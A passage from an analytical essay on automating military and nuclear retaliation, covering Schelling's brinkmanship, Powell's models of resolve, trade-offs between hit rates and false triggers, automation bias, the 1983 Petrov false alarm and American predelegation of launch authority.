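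A rival can verify part of the claim from the hardware. An uncrewed submarine without a communications link can't obey a recall order, so a rival who knows its design knows that no one can override it after it leaves port. Horowitz discusses Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo that could in theory wait for years near an enemy coast, although people dispute whether it exists. Even a rival who could see every part of such a weapon wouldn't know what would set it off. The presence of a crew doesn't prove that people make the decisions either, because the crew may simply do what the computer recommends.

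Governments that want to reassure a rival face the same difficulty, because the rival can't check a promise any more easily than a threat. Britain, China, France and the United States have all said that they won't let AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of those decisions. If a rival still thinks there is a 1 in 14 chance that a machine would respond, the promise hasn't reassured it, though it is still deterred.

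Horowitz proposes confidence-building measures, which are less formal than arms control treaties. One is an agreement to keep a human in the loop for nuclear launches, which would rule out automatic triggers. States that fear losing their leaders in a fast attack might refuse to sign, and they also have the most reason to automate. Another is an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would tell each other about autonomous systems in the field, partly because it is hard to convince anyone that a software accident really was an accident. Horowitz expects this to work best in peacetime. Neither measure would let a rival verify who or what controls a weapon, so in a crisis both would depend on trust built earlier.

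Stronger proof would reveal more, and Horowitz warns that disclosure could expose a military's capabilities or help an adversary make its own AI more reliable. The easiest information to share may be safety technology comparable to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but Horowitz says it is unclear how that would work technically.

Disclosure can also show a rival how to defeat the system. In the deterrence game, a challenger that knows the system is real needs the same 93% confidence that it can get past the system before it tries. A general description probably won't make the challenger that confident, but a full copy of the software to practise on might.

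Theory offers some support for partial disclosure. Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, studies rules that depend on the other side's rule, and shows that complete transparency is impossible if every conceivable rule is allowed. Suppose there were a complete list of rules, each with a reply to every rule on the list. One could always write a new rule whose reply to each listed rule differs from that rule's reply to itself. The new rule would differ from every rule on the list, so the list wasn't complete.

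Players can cooperate with less transparency than that. In one of Wärneryd's examples, a prisoner's dilemma, each player sees only which of two classes the other's rule belongs to. The first class contains a single rule, which cooperates with its own class and defects against the other. The second class contains all the remaining rules. Both players choosing the first class is an equilibrium in which they cooperate. Each player needs to know what the other would do to someone who cooperates, but their rules don't have to be identical.

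This suggests that a military should show that its system holds fire if the rival complies and responds if it doesn't, while keeping the system's sensors and exact thresholds secret. Even this could be too much to reveal without something in return, so DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional on the other side's commitment not to exploit it. Inspectors would also have to verify repeatedly that the software behaves this way, since a government could install a different version as soon as they left.

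## Threats that leave something to chance

The automated rules discussed so far are meant to trigger a response every time a rival defies them. In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", Schelling described a threat whose outcome is uncertain even to the side that makes it. A leader who makes this threat says that if the confrontation goes on, war may come whether or not he chooses it.

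The uncertainty has to come from something the leader doesn't fully control, such as a false alarm, a reckless ally or the confused way governments make decisions under pressure. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, but if he rocks the boat hard enough that it might capsize, the other has a reason to row. Schelling thought the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky in this way.

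A leader who says only that he "may" retaliate, and keeps the decision for himself, is close to bluffing. His rival can work out that he would rather not retaliate, and will be surer of this after he lets one provocation pass. A real risk stays credible after such a test, since someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has learned little about the danger of the next. Suppose a challenger in the two-move deterrence game thinks there is an even chance that the defender has a machine that responds to an advance one time in four. The challenger then puts the risk of war at 12.5%, which is enough to deter it. If three advances, perhaps made by disobedient local commanders, drew no response, its estimate would fall only to 7.4%, which is still just enough. If the machine were supposed to respond every time, a single unanswered advance would show that it was fake. These figures and those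 below use the illustrative payoffs, except where they come from a named model.

A threat that only risks war also does less harm to the defender if it fails than a threat of certain war. It might fail because the defender misjudged the challenger or because the challenger's leaders lost control of their own forces. A machine that responds 10% of the time, and otherwise leaves the defender to concede, still deters an ordinary challenger. Against a challenger determined to advance, it gives the defender an expected payoff of −0.1, compared with −10 for a machine that always responds. The defender therefore gains from having the 10% machine as long as the chance of meeting a determined challenger is below about 65%, whereas the limit for a machine that always responds was 15%.

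A party can take a small risk only if the danger rises gradually. Schelling imagines a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver accelerates and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. If the car were safe at any speed below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it. Schelling therefore describes the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, where one may slip despite trying not to. Brinkmanship, in this sense, means deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one doesn't completely control.

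### How much risk is enough

A side's critical risk is the highest probability of disaster it will accept rather than yield. If A hands its choice to a machine in the base crisis game, B faces the same gamble as with a fait accompli, because standing wins B the prize unless the machine responds. If the machine responds with probability *r*, B's expected payoff is 4 − 14*r* from standing and 1 from yielding, so its critical risk is again 3/14, or about 21%. The 3 is B's gain from winning instead of yielding, and the 14 is the difference between its payoffs from winning and from disaster.

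A machine that carries out its threat one time in four is therefore enough to make B yield, because B's expected payoff from standing would be 0.5. A gets 4 when B yields, just as it would with a machine that always responds. If B stands anyway, A's expected payoff is −1.75 instead of −10. If the disaster payoff were −100, a machine that responded one time in thirty would be enough.

A state that wants to force a rival out of territory can create a risk that continues until the rival leaves. Schelling imagined a "little black box" containing a roulette wheel, which spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. Its owner tells the Russians the odds and shows them that only their compliance will stop it. The odds must be low, because the box may go off while they are still complying. As with any compellent deadline in the base game, A gains only if the total risk stays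 below 1 in 12, which gives B eight days to comply at 1% a day but only one day at 5%.

In a footnote, Schelling observed that the tactic may be less risky when the mechanism is more automatic. If a person could switch the box off, the Russians might hold out to see whether he lost his nerve, and the wheel would keep spinning while they waited.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists the four usual ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would also hurt the threatener: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational. Schelling's idea doesn't fit neatly among them, because the owner of the black box is irrevocably bound to a chance of war rather than to war itself, and can be perfectly sane.

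### Powell's contest of resolve

In most crises both sides can raise the risk, and each has to guess how much the other will bear. The political scientist Robert Powell built several models of this contest. His 1987 paper explicitly modeled each side's uncertainty about the other. In *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of his 1990 book, states take steps that make a massive attack more likely, instead of threatening to launch one deliberately.

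Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, gives a simple model of threats that leave something to chance. The risk of losing control rises for as long as the crisis lasts. Each state decides how far to let it rise before quitting, and the one that holds on longer wins, unless disaster comes first. Powell calls critical risk "resolve", and his formula also gives 3/14 for the base game.

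If both states know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute state knows it would be outlasted and gives way before running any risk. Crises occur only when each side thinks it may well be the more resolute. While neither quits, each learns that the other is more resolute than it had thought, until one decides that its remaining chance of winning isn't worth the danger.

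Powell compares this to an auction in which both bidders pay the lower bid. If one state is prepared to let the risk reach 8% and the other 5%, the second quits at 5%, and both have run a 5% risk. States bid far less than their resolve. In Powell's main example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept 10% for certain victory, but holding on a little longer only improves its chances of winning. A state with a critical risk of 21% may therefore back down long before the risk gets that high.

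Which state backs down depends on beliefs as well as on resolve. A state backs down sooner if it thinks its rival is resolute, and holds on longer if its rival thinks the same of it. The more resolute side can therefore lose. Powell's 1988 follow-up also found that greater resolve can make a state less likely to win, and that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. In the 2003 model, more resolve always means holding on longer, so the 1988 finding about resolve depends on how the modeller sets up the crisis.

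Powell cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's result that, in this kind of model, the total risk states run does not depend on how quickly the danger grows. If a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, states quit sooner. People who fear that AI will make crises more dangerous by speeding them up must therefore also assume that events will move too fast for leaders to quit in time. That assumption is quite plausible with fast weapons.

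These models leave out military strength. Powell added it in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), where using more force also raises the risk of losing control. A challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. When extra force adds more to the risk, highly violent conflict becomes less likely and less violent conflict becomes more likely. A machine that was more likely to respond to a larger attack would have this effect, so a state that installed one should expect fewer invasions and more small incursions.

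Others doubt that shared risk is what coerces an opponent. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed rival if the attacker can expect a limited military success without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect. A state with such an option has less need to rely on shared risk. But *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models conventional wars that may turn nuclear by accident, so even a limited option may carry some of the risk Schelling described.

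### Can a machine supply the chance?

In Powell's 2003 model, the risk rises by itself, and neither state can do anything about it except quit. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022), object that in real crises somebody still has to decide, after any accident, whether to start a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and American warning systems gave false alarms, but Kennedy and Khrushchev could still choose how to respond. Pauly and McDermott compare this situation to that of a climber who has fallen onto a ledge, perhaps injured, and can then decide whether to jump or climb back up.

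In their view, the chance comes mostly from people. A leader may panic, misread the enemy or want revenge, and neither side can be sure that the other's leader won't. They allow for two cases in which the decision is no longer the leader's: predelegation, which gives it to a subordinate, and a doomsday machine that already exists.

The best argument that automation adds something to brinkmanship is that a machine that can start a war without asking anyone removes the last human decision. Its owner therefore doesn't have to seem unstable for the risk to be real, and a rival can't reduce the risk by getting to know the owner better. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes how President Putin manipulated uncertainty to deter NATO from supporting Ukraine, and how the United States learned by doing and developed a strategy to reduce that uncertainty. Such experience can reveal what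 a government will tolerate, but it can't change the probability that a machine will start a war.

Johnson suggests another possible advantage. If the danger comes from something outside both sides, the crisis is less a test of wills, and a state may lose less status by stepping back. Suppose this raises B's payoff for yielding from 1 to 1.5. B's critical risk then falls from 21% to about 18%, so A can use a smaller threat.

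However, most automated response rules leave nothing to chance if they work, because they always respond to the same event in the same way. Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence*, compares such a system to a driver in a game of Chicken who throws out the steering wheel. Payne also describes a Jaguar Land Rover concept for a self-driving car with cartoon eyes that look at pedestrians. The car will always stop for pedestrians, and if they were sure of that, they would step out in front of it whenever they liked. The eyes make them a little less sure. Similarly, a rival that knows what triggers a military machine can act freely just below that threshold.

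A government could deliberately build in a lottery, but it would then have to tell its citizens that it had left a decision about war to a random number. Schelling noted that governments have strong public-relations reasons not to admit even that they might blunder into war.

A learning system might introduce chance without a lottery, because nobody can fully predict what it will do. Payne imagines a "Universal Schelling Machine", an AI that can escalate a confrontation on its own. Its owner has given up control, like the driver without a steering wheel, but neither side knows whether the machine will escalate. Schelling's black box also binds its owner to an uncertain outcome. Payne thinks this uncertainty should make everyone more cautious.

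No one knows the exact odds that the machine will respond, and B decides whether to yield based on its own estimate. Suppose B thinks the chance is 10% and stands firm, but the true chance is 40%. War then follows in two crises out of five, and A gains nothing from the additional risk. The people on Schelling's slope can't measure the risk exactly either, but they can reduce it by cancelling an alert or recalling a ship. A government can't reduce the risk from a machine it has no way to stop. An override would let it do so, but would also bring back the contest of nerves that automation was meant to avoid.

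An unpredictable machine also gives a rival less reason to comply. Pauly and McDermott discuss President Nixon's "madman theory", his plan to make North Vietnam think he was angry enough to do anything. As part of this plan, Nixon sent 18 nuclear-armed B-52 bombers towards Soviet airspace in 1969. The plan failed because the North Vietnamese concluded that he was calculating and trying to manipulate them. It might also have failed if they had believed him, since someone who really is out of control may attack whether or not they give in. A rival would have the same doubt about a machine that nobody understands, especially if the machine is also prone to false triggers.

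The rival may also blame the risk on the government that built the machine. The North Vietnamese resented Nixon's attempt and resisted more firmly, and Pauly and McDermott point out that anger makes people readier to take risks. If B's leaders found it humiliating to yield to a machine, so that yielding was worth 0 to them instead of 1, their critical risk would rise to about 29%, and the machine that responds one time in four would no longer make them yield. Johnson's suggestion that stepping back would be less damaging is equally plausible, so whether the threat works may depend on which effect is stronger.

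Johnson concludes that the dangers of using chance in AI-enabled warfare outweigh any likely bargaining benefit. Removing human control would frighten both sides and give hackers more ways to block or trigger a launch. Johnson's earlier article, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, tentatively concludes that combining more automation with less human decision-making would probably make inadvertent escalation more likely. Johnson acknowledges that the arguments are mostly deductive because there is little evidence about nuclear escalation.

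Payne adds that the fear such a machine inspires is useful only if the rival hasn't switched on one of its own. Two machines wouldn't necessarily escalate to total devastation, but it is unclear when either would back down, since they don't feel fear as people do. If each independently carried out its threat one time in four, at least one would do so in about 44% of the crises in which neither side yielded.

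## Deterrence gained against the risk of accidental war

The risk in Schelling's black box ends when the rival gives way, but a false trigger can start a war with a rival that has done nothing forbidden, and the machine's owner suffers that war too. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call the nuclear version of this problem the "always-never dilemma", because a nuclear organisation must always be ready to launch on order and must never launch by accident. They cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thinks it is effectively impossible to do both.

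### Hit rates and false triggers

Two numbers describe how well an automated response rule does these two jobs. The hit rate, *h*, is the probability that the machine responds if the rival attacks. The false-trigger rate, *f*, is the probability that it responds over the same period if the rival doesn't. Suppose an attack gains the rival *g* and retaliation costs it *L*:

- Attacking is worth *g* − *hL* to the rival.
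- Holding back is worth −*fL*.

The rival therefore holds back when *g* is at most (*h* − *f*)*L*. False triggers weaken deterrence because a machine that may strike anyway gives the rival less reason to hold back. If *h* and *f* were equal, holding back would make the rival no safer, and any gain would justify an attack.

With the illustrative values *g* = 2 and *L* = 20, the rival holds back if *h* − *f* is at least 0.1. Two very different rules meet this condition.

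| Rule | Hit rate | False-trigger rate per year | Largest gain it deters | Chance of a false trigger in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 18.8 | 26% |
| Cautious | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 6.0 | 0.3% |

Both rules deter this rival, but the responsive rule is nearly 90 times as likely to start a war by accident. Its higher hit rate matters only against a rival whose gain is between 6 and 18.8. If the defender loses 20 in a war and 2 in an unanswered attack, the responsive rule is better only when the yearly chance of facing such a rival is above about 2.7%, which amounts to a better than even chance over 30 years.

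A state could make the responsive machine safer by having it respond to only one alarm in nine, chosen at random. That would leave just enough deterrence to hold the rival back and would cut the 30-year risk to about 3%. The cautious rule would still be about ten times safer, because its hit rate is 3,000 times its false-trigger rate, while the responsive rule's hit rate is only 95 times its false-trigger rate. If a state can adjust how often a machine responds, this ratio is a better guide to the machine's quality than the hit rate alone.

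In these examples, false triggers do more harm by causing accidents than by weakening deterrence. But a rival that expects to face the machine for decades may consider the accumulated risk of an accident. Suppose the machine has a hit rate of 0.30 and a false-trigger rate of 0.01 a year, and an attack would end the danger from the machine whether or not the machine responded. Attacking now would leave the rival 4 worse off on balance. Waiting 30 years would leave it 5.2 worse off if it weighs future losses the same as present ones, so it attacks. It would not attack if it looked only one year ahead.

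Nobody can confirm a false-trigger rate as low as 0.0001 a year by watching a machine run. Thirty years without a false trigger would only rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 10% a year. Confirming the cautious rule's rate this way would take about 30,000 years. Testing helps, but it misses some faults. Horowitz and colleagues recall that in 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line.

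In the base crisis game with the illustrative payoffs, as with the hurried system in the race to commit, A gains from automating alone only if the chance of a false trigger per crisis is below 1/12, or about 8%. This limit equals each state's probability of standing when neither is committed. A state that chooses to stand runs a 1 in 12 risk that its rival also stands. The machine removes that risk but can misfire, so A gains only if the risk of a misfire is smaller. If the disaster payoff were −100, the limit would be 1 in 102.

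As the machine's false-trigger rate rises, war becomes more likely well before A stops gaining from using the machine. Without machines, both states stand firm and go to war in 1 crisis in 144. If the machine triggers falsely in just under 1 crisis in 12, war is nearly 12 times as likely, yet A is still slightly better off with the machine than without it. B also has less reason to yield, because yielding no longer keeps it safe. The hit rate required to make B yield is 28% at that false-trigger rate, up from 21% with no false triggers.

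The limit applies to each crisis, but a machine that is always on can also misfire between crises. If crises come once a decade, a false-trigger rate of 1% a year adds up to 9.6% per crisis, and A would do better without the machine. A government can reduce this risk by switching the system on only when a crisis begins. Horowitz and colleagues report that former Soviet officers have said this was the plan for Perimeter.

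### Which warnings a rule should ignore

Real warning systems produce evidence of varying strength, so whoever writes the rule has to decide how strong the evidence must be to trigger retaliation. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study this decision with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, one of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to strike. The defender sees a signal that may give a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker, and then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. Each potential attacker compares its gain from attacking with how much an attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation. The condition that *g* is at most (*h* − *f*)*L* is a simple case of this comparison.

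In a formal model of deterrence, reducing false alarms provably always strengthens deterrence, because an attack then raises the chance of retaliation by more and a defender who sees an alarm has more reason to believe it. It is also provable in the model that no attacker strikes more often when the defender can commit to a rule in advance than when it decides afterwards.

However, the best rule isn't simply a more aggressive one. In one example, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack half the time. It is equally likely to gain a quarter as much as it would lose from retaliation or just as much.

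| Evidence | Chance if no attack | Chance if attack | Retaliation, deciding afterwards | Retaliation, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/6 | Never | Never |
| Middling | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Never |
| Strong | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Middling evidence of an attack is equally likely whether or not one has happened. Retaliating in response to it therefore raises the false-trigger rate as much as the hit rate, so it deters nobody. A defender who decides after seeing the evidence still retaliates half the time when it is middling, because attacks are so frequent that such evidence is as likely as not to come from a real attack. The best rule ignores middling evidence and responds more often to strong evidence.

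The defender's hit rate falls from 42% to 37.5%, while its false-trigger rate halves from 25% to 12.5%. The gap between them grows from 17 to 25 percentage points, which is just enough to deter the attacker when its gain is small. The attacker then attacks at half its opportunities instead of all of them, even though the defender answers a smaller share of attacks.

This use of commitment differs from Schelling's because the defender's difficulty in the model is uncertainty about who is guilty, not reluctance to fight. The model also assumes that a mistake does a fixed amount of harm to the defender and that nobody retaliates against the defender for it. A mistaken response in a military crisis could start a war, so the case for ignoring weak evidence is stronger there than in the model.

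Commitment can also change the value of better intelligence. In another example, the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and can sometimes find it after an attack. An apparent attack without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the Americans retaliate less often after one, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. With the same numbers, a defender with a binding rule can deter every attack whether or not it knows about the snippet, and knowing about it lets the defender cut the chance of mistaken retaliation from about 17% to 8%.

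When there are several potential attackers, each may escape blame because the defender suspects the others. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the rest less, so the rest attack more too. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In 1998, American investigators traced intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. An automated rule that struck the first suspect would have hit Iraq. Publishing the trigger might even tempt a third party to set it off to make two other states fight, a motive the model leaves out.

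In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) advise governments to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back when it isn't. An automated rule can follow this advice more reliably than an angry cabinet, provided the rule's designers have correctly judged which evidence is strong.

### What an override gives back

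Letting a person stop the machine could reduce the risk of accidental war but also undermine deterrence. If officers caught 90% of false triggers, the responsive rule's 30-year risk would fall from 26% to about 3%. But in the two-move deterrence game, leaders would also cancel every response to a real attack, so the hit rate would fall to zero.

A state might reduce the risk of accidental war and keep most of the deterrence by giving an officer authority to stop the machine only on evidence that the alarm is false. The officer would judge whether an attack had happened, but would have no say in whether to respond to it. The machine would then be less likely to respond to a false alarm and almost as likely to respond to a real attack. Deterrence would still depend on the rival believing that the leaders couldn't order the officer to declare a false alarm. Norway's 1949 directive, under which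 officers were to treat every order to stop as false, suggests a partial answer, since an officer following such a rule could still report a broken sensor.

Delay helps if waiting brings better evidence. According to accounts collected by Horowitz and colleagues, Perimeter was to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then check for contact with the General Staff. It would allow between about 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt. Evidence of an explosion is much less likely to be a false alarm than a missile warning is. And if the country has already suffered a nuclear attack, its leaders have less left to save by holding back. In a dispute over an island, however, leaders might lose their nerve during the same delay, and it would give the rival time to finish taking the island.

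A milder response is another possible safeguard, but it needs a more responsive machine. If retaliation inflicted a loss of only 4 on the rival instead of 20, an accident would do less damage. The responsive rule would still deter an attack worth 2, but the cautious rule no longer would. Baliga and colleagues warn that a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence if the defender hasn't committed itself, because it will be tempted to use that weapon in place of a stronger one whenever the evidence is doubtful.

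### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

An override prevents accidents only if the person in charge disagrees with the machine when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies, contributed to the loss of the British aircraft and a second friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Yet both times, the American Patriot missile crews had the authority to decide whether to fire. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators later described a culture of "trusting the system without question".

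The first direct experiment on a military population is more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tested in May 2025, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

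Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

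Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. Those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. If officers with an override missed false triggers at the cadets' rate, the responsive rule's 30-year risk would be about 2.5%, and at the civilians' rate about 5%.

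Those illustrative figures are probably too optimistic. Participants made their own identification before they saw the advice, whereas an officer watching a missile warning may have only the machine's sensors to go on. The participants also risked nothing, and cadets aren't serving officers. The experiment could test only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, not errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

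Military training may not explain all of the gap between the groups. The two surveys were taken three years apart, during a period of rapid AI adoption, and Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias is strongest among people who know only a little about AI. The cadets' errors also may not have come from trust in machines specifically, since across all treatments they switched answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%).

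They did respond to the adviser's reputation, switching 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. That is sensible, but it is a problem for overrides, because governments will presumably automate only with systems they consider well tested, and people are least inclined to question those systems. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind with aids that are consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. Operators also get very little practice at catching failures when a system rarely fails.

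People can also reject correct advice from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew dismissed the ship's computer system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In the experiment, cadets failed to switch to correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the number of rounds suggests that they include people who agreed with the AI from the start. Still, an override that lets people start a response as well as stop one can add false triggers.

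### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, but the system gave the alert its highest confidence rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer responsible for warning the Soviet leadership, reported the alert as a malfunction. He later said that he had a "funny feeling" in his gut and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

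A rule that launched on a high-confidence satellite warning would have started a nuclear war on the night of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, which was probably too high. That estimate would be right only if such false alarms were about as rare as American surprise attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that a surprise attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year and the system raises a false alarm like this once a decade. About 99% of these alarms would then be false, even if the system reported high confidence in them.

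Petrov's case supports only letting people override a machine's judgment that an attack is under way. He wasn't deciding whether the Soviet Union should retaliate, so he didn't face the temptation to back down that weakens a commitment to do so. He also had no missiles to launch, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too if he had passed it on, so it is impossible to know how close the world came to war. The incident does show that an officer can resist automation bias, although the Patriot crews are evidence that officers sometimes don't.

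Petrov's gut feeling also couldn't distinguish a false alarm from a real attack that looked the same on his screen. A second source of evidence could have, and a machine can be equally cautious if it requires one. Suppose a rule uses two sensors, each with the responsive rule's illustrative rates, and responds only if both report an attack. Its hit rate is about 0.90 and its false-trigger rate is at most 0.0001 a year, so it deters almost as well as the responsive rule and is at least as safe as the cautious one. This works only if the sensors fail independently. A software fault in both, or a hacker with access to both, would push the false-trigger rate back towards 0.01 a year.

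## Launch authority given in advance to officers and machines

Governments with nuclear weapons faced the trade-off between hit rates and false triggers decades before anyone suggested giving the decision to AI. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma, because the weapons should always work when properly ordered and never otherwise. Measures that serve one goal tend to harm the other. For example, a lock that stops a thief can also stop an officer who has genuine orders but not the code.

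Predelegation makes retaliation more likely. If only the president may order a launch, an enemy that kills the president may escape retaliation. If several commanders may order one, the enemy has to stop all of them, but any of them could also launch by mistake or without good cause. Suppose, for illustration, that the commanders act independently, and that each has a 60% chance of retaliating once the leaders are dead and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching wrongly.

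| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one retaliates | Chance of a wrongful launch in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 9% |
| 7 | 99.8% | 19% |

Increasing the number of commanders from three to seven adds only 6 percentage points to the chance of retaliation but more than doubles the risk of a wrongful launch.

Officers and machines fail in different ways. An officer may see that an order makes no sense, but may also refuse a genuine one, panic, or use the weapons for private ends. A machine has no fear or ambition, but it will carry out orders from anyone who steals its codes or feeds it convincing false data. Machines with the same software will also make the same mistakes at the same time. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. The crew at one centre obeyed, and those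 at the others recognised the order as an error (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Thirty identical machines would probably all have obeyed. However, the order was only to raise readiness, and nobody knows how many crews would have dismissed a genuine order.

Dividing launch codes protects against misuse by junior officers, but somebody has to hold all the parts. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian militaries each had every code needed for an all-out attack, despite the common belief that they depended on codes from their presidents. The Soviet system also put a check on the leader. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, the supreme commander could issue a launch order only after a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he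 and the defence minister would have had to order someone to generate that signal by hand.

### American commanders with advance authority

In 1956, President Dwight Eisenhower approved the first American instructions giving nuclear launch authority in advance, which let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959, he approved instructions that let the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands order the use of nuclear weapons in an emergency that left no time for a presidential decision. The Archive found that presidents accepted almost automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

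*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reproduces the instructions with some passages still secret. They list the attacks that could justify a nuclear response, including a submarine launching missiles at the United States and a major assault by "Sino-Soviet" forces on foreign territory where large American forces were based. The predelegated authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

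Eisenhower worked on the wording himself because he worried that a commander might assume launch authority "through accident or misinformation". He said that giving this authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted commanders to know for a fact that the United States had suffered a nuclear attack before they retaliated. But he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation.

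The instructions didn't clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas, so if Soviet-led troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons. This looks like the kind of commitment Schelling had in mind, because a nuclear threat is more believable from a general whose army is collapsing than from a president in Washington. But Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that they would leak to the allies, who might restrict the weapons or even expel the American forces. The public learned that the instructions existed only in the early 1980s.

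A secret instruction that applies only when the president can't be reached does little to bind the president. It was meant to allow retaliation if the president couldn't decide, whereas Schelling's problem was a leader who could decide but would prefer to back down.

John F. Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, although his aide McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The instructions therefore applied during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide. But a year later he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version, which Johnson understood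 to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

The updated orders, code-named Furtherance, had a serious flaw. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) shows that they called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. China would have suffered the same retaliation for a Soviet attack as for its own, so even if Beijing had known about the orders, they would have given it no reason to stay out of a war that Moscow had started.

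In October 1968, Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the instructions that gave commanders launch authority in advance. The new instructions allowed a limited response against the country responsible for an attack, and required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the old arrangement "dangerous". It had remained in place through at least four years of secret review, although the reviewers had strong reason to get it right.

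The public record on predelegation is thin after 1968. Blair presumed in 1993 that some form of it was still in effect. In 2012, Burr wrote that its status was still not public and that plans to protect the presidential line of succession might have replaced it.

### Who makes the decision in Perimeter

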